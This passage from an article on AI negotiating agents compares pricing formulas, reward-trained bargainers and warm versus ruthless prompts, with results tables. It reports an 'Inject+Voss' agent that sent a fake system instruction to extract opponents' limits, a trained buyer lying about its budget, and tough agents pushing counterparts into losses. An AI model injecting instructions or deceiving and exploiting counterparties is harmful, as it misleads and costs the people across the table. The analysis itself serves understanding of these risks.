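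The language model could still cause losses by writing the wrong number or adding a promise, such as payment for waiting time. A program can easily check the number before the message goes out, but promises are harder to catch. The experiments don't measure this risk because the broker's messages were fixed templates, even when a language model played the carriers.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler rules in 105,000 simulated negotiations against scripted carriers. In the table, savings are the part of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker kept. The last column multiplies savings by the deal rate, so failed talks count as zero.

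| Broker's rule | Deals | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late concessions (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Steady concessions (β = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Early concessions (β = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |
| Matching the carrier's concessions | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 |
| New formula | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 |

The new formula did worst on the last measure. Its main advantage was that it never withdrew an offer, while the three fixed curves sometimes did. The simulation's results didn't reflect this advantage because none of the scripted carriers walked out over a withdrawn offer.

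A language model with 20 billion parameters did about as well as the formula when it set its own prices. In a smaller comparison, the model closed 69.6 percent of its negotiations and saved 0.642 per deal, while the formula closed 64.4 percent and saved 0.690. Averaged over all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, the model saved 0.447 and the formula saved 0.444. The model, which had not been told to avoid withdrawing offers, did so an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. Since the two saved about the same amount, the reasons to choose the formula are that it is cheap to run, easy to audit and unaffected by pleading.

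The formula is also easy to predict. The broker never walks out before the last round, so a carrier who knows the formula risks nothing by waiting for the highest offer. In the simulations, the formula saved 0.813 of the range against a carrier that conceded steadily, but only 0.666 against one that hardly moved until after round 7. Both carriers always got a deal, so stalling earned the second one about 15 percent of the range at no risk.

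Reacting to the carrier doesn't necessarily help. The rule that matched concessions saved only 0.611 against the same staller, partly because it sometimes made an extra concession to restart stalled talks. A firm could vary the deadline or end some talks early at random, but it would lose some profitable deals. The formula still limits the loss, because nobody can argue the broker into paying more than the target.

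### Training on money earned

If preference training makes models agreeable, rewarding them for their financial results might make them less so. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt with a fixed calculation, without human raters. The model plays the same negotiation several times, and training makes the replies from its higher-scoring attempts more likely and those from its lower-scoring attempts less likely.

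*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes how this worked for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned to buy 802 products taken from Amazon price histories. A purchase within budget earned:

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

If the budget is 56 dollars and the seller's cost is 20, the model scores 0.72 for paying 30 and zero for paying 56 or reaching no deal. An offer above the budget ends the talks with a score of −1, so the model learns to walk away rather than overpay.

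The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. A program blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from that kind of mistake.

The buyer's behaviour went through four stages in 60 iterations of training:

- Up to iteration 12, it learned to open lower. It had started out by offering close to its whole budget.
- From 12 to 20, it opened so low that the seller often refused, and the talks dragged on.
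- From 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals.
- From 30 to 60, it lowered them again but kept the seller talking, and still closed about 90 percent of its deals.

With a budget of 56 dollars for one beauty product, the untrained model opened at 50 and went to 56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at 10, moved to 25 and bought the product for 30 after telling the seller it could go no higher.

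The researchers attribute the last stage to better persuasion, but the buyer faced the same seller throughout, so it may also have learned what that seller would tolerate. Its average reward was 0.77 against this seller and 0.41 against GPT-5.4. Some of that drop reflects a tougher opponent, because GPT-5.4 as a buyer also earned less against its own copy (0.18) than against the original seller (0.40).

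Size made less difference than training. Against the original seller, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, earned 0.34. The researchers also told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly everything. These are the average rewards:

| Seller | Trained 30B buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 |
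| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |

The trained model did best every time, but the table doesn't show that training made it more resistant to pleading. Begging lowered its result by 0.07, compared with only 0.02 for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer still came out ahead because it started from a much better position. More importantly, the hostile sellers were all language models following a short description, and a begging model is a poor substitute for a journalist who will spend 140 messages on a story about a Soviet vending machine.

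How well a trained agent holds its price depends heavily on the details of the reward. The reward that Bergemann and colleagues used gave a model no reason to prefer walking away to selling at a loss. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen seller against OpenAI's o3-mini as the buyer, in cases where no price suited both sides. The seller sold at a loss in 4 percent of these cases before training, 0.25 percent after learning from examples of good bargaining, and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter version hardly ever sold at a loss at any stage.

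A seller can also hold its price by finding another buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* applied the same kind of training to a seller with several simulated buyers and too few messages to haggle fully with all of them. Untrained models tended to stick with the highest bidder so far. The trained seller also explored what the other buyers would pay, and earned considerably more. Much of that gain would disappear for a seller with only one customer and plenty of stock.

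### Patience by prompt

Training is expensive, and most companies that deploy an agent can only change its prompt. Telling agents to be tough had no detectable benefit in Anthropic's employee marketplace. Notes and planning like those Zhu and colleagues added to GPT-5 help weak models much more than strong ones.

Numbers may work better than adjectives in an agent's instructions. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract talks, the stated cost of delay explained most of the split, and they point out that a firm can choose the figure it gives its agent. If delay costs the firm 10 percent a round, for example, it can tell the agent that delay costs 5 percent.

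Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows why this could pay. If the first mover keeps a fraction δ₁ of the value after each round of delay and the second mover keeps δ₂, the first mover's share is:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both negotiators keep 0.9 of the value of a deal after each round of delay, the first mover gets a 0.53 share. If the first mover keeps 0.95, that share rises to 0.69, because the second mover knows that holding out will hurt her more than her opponent.

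That only works if the second mover believes the figure. Liang and Xu announced the figures to both agents, but a customer can't read a shop chatbot's prompt, and has no particular reason to believe the chatbot if it says it is in no hurry. The prompted figure might still make the agent concede more slowly, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much slower concessions alone would gain from a person.

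More patience isn't always better, either. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. The firm also still bears the real cost of delay. If each round costs it 5 percent of the remaining value and a more patient agent takes three rounds longer, only 86 percent of the value is left, so the agent has to win a share about 17 percent larger to break even.

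### Warm agents and ruthless ones

The largest test of an agent's manner is a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in February 2025. Participants wrote prompts for agents, and each agent negotiated with every other one over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations*, all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth.

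Warm agents reached deals more often. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, and that it struggled to claim value as a result. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. It was instructed to build rapport, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal.

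The evidence that warm agents reach more deals is stronger than the evidence that they get worse terms in those deals. The 2025 version of the research paper found that warm agents claimed less in completed deals and dominant agents claimed more. The final version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, expanded the analysis from about 120,000 negotiations to more than 180,000, so the estimate may have changed. In an MIT article about the final version, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh writes that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but hit more impasses. Neither that article nor the press release repeats the finding that warm agents claimed less in completed deals.

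Participants wrote their own prompts, so the prompts that made agents warm may also have contained other good ideas. The opponents were also all copies of GPT-4o-mini, the model whose sellers gave away the whole surplus in the house sale. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. From these, the 2025 version reports a correlation of 0.54 between how people and other agents rated the experience. This suggests that people also like warm agents, but not that people pay those agents more.

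People may pay friendly agents less, since the nice agents that Mell and Gratch tested lost to people more often than the nasty ones did. A friendly tone may keep a customer talking but also encourage him to keep asking for a lower price. An agent whose prices come from a formula could safely be friendly, since asking again would gain the customer nothing.

The competition suggests another advantage of separating price from talk. An agent called "Inject+Voss" did well by sending a fake system instruction that asked its opponent to list its offers, including its best and final one. This tactic tries to override the opponent's instructions rather than bargain. A model that receives only the next offer doesn't know the limit, so it can't reveal it, however convincing the request.

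### More per deal, less overall

Suppose an agent selling the house closes 95 percent of its talks and gains 5,000 dollars on each sale. It averages 4,750 per negotiation. A firmer agent gains 6,500 on each sale but closes only 70 percent of its talks, so it averages 4,550. The firmer agent earns more only if:

its deal rate > old deal rate × old gain / new gain

Here it would need to close more than 73 percent.

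This happened to one of the sellers that Bergemann and colleagues trained. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3 percent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4 percent of the surplus in each deal, which averages to 38 percent once failed negotiations are included. After it learned from examples of good bargaining, it took a much larger share of each deal, at most 68 percent, but closed only 49.3 percent of its negotiations. Its average across all negotiations was therefore no more than 34 percent.

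The same training helped the 8-billion-parameter seller. Its share of the surplus per deal rose from 32.5 to 60.6 percent, while its deal rate fell by only about 10 points, from roughly 78 percent. Its average share across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, rose from about 25 to about 41 percent. A firm can't tell from the training method alone whether it will help, so it has to measure both the price and the deal rate.

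A refused offer also does more harm in some settings than in others. The greedy Bayesian agents that Qian and colleagues tested could risk refusal because each player could propose again later, but a shop may never see a customer again once he leaves. Language models playing the other side may be a poor guide to this risk. In the freight simulations, the formula reached a deal with 4.4 percent of scripted hardliners and 52.9 percent of those played by a language model.

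Firmness can also lose later business. If a customer brings a profit *m* each time and returns with probability *r*, the expected total is:

m / (1 − r)

Suppose a customer brings in 100 dollars a deal and has a 90 percent chance of returning after each one. That customer is worth 1,000 dollars. An agent that earns 120 dollars a deal but lowers the chance of returning to 85 percent reduces that to 800. The risk is real, since suppliers who faced a competitive chatbot in experiments by Herold and colleagues were less keen to deal with it again.

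Generosity isn't a reliable way to win people's cooperation either. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4 agents prompted to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents, which aimed for equal outcomes while still protecting their own interests, overcame people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. The game didn't involve negotiating a price, but the result suggests that a firm's agent can protect the firm's interests without being selfish.

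### Duties to the other side

An agent that holds firm against skilled bargainers may take far too much from everyone else. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller and opened at about three times its cost. It took 67.7 percent of the surplus when the buyer was also o3, and 88.4 percent when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer. A shop's customers also differ in skill, and those who don't know they are supposed to haggle would pay the most.

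Tough agents can also push the other side into a loss. When o3 was the buyer and no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 percent of negotiations. The o3 agent kept to its own limit almost every time, so its principal would have had no reason to complain. A small supplier in GPT-4.1's place would have lost real money on those sales.

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, a tougher agent can reduce the other side's share by more than it raises its own. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained Qwen buyer took 23 points more of the surplus than a GPT-5.4 buyer did, but it closed only 75 percent of its deals, compared with 91 percent for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The seller's average share therefore fell by 39 points, from about 73 percent to 34 percent.

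Long-term partners may regret this even if they don't care about fairness. PYMNTS describes a hypothetical case by Rohan Sharma in which an agent follows its instructions perfectly, extracts small gains from many supplier contracts, and drives a critical supplier out of business.

According to Loupia, Anthropic has been consulting law firms on this problem. Lawyers are sensible people to ask because they represent one party but still have obligations to others. However, a customer haggling with a shop's chatbot usually has no one representing him, whereas a lawyer's opponent often has a lawyer too.

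The consultation doesn't settle how much an agent may bluff. The trained buyer said it could go no higher than 30 dollars when it had 26 more to spend. Many people would accept that lie from a human haggler, but they might object more if a company told it in thousands of conversations, especially to customers who take a computer's price as a fact.

Limits on how much the agent gains are easier to enforce than limits on how it talks to customers. A firm that sets a lowest price for its selling agent can also set a highest one, so that customers who never haggle don't pay far more than others. The firm would earn less from those customers, and training an agent only on money earned would give it no incentive to suggest such a cap.
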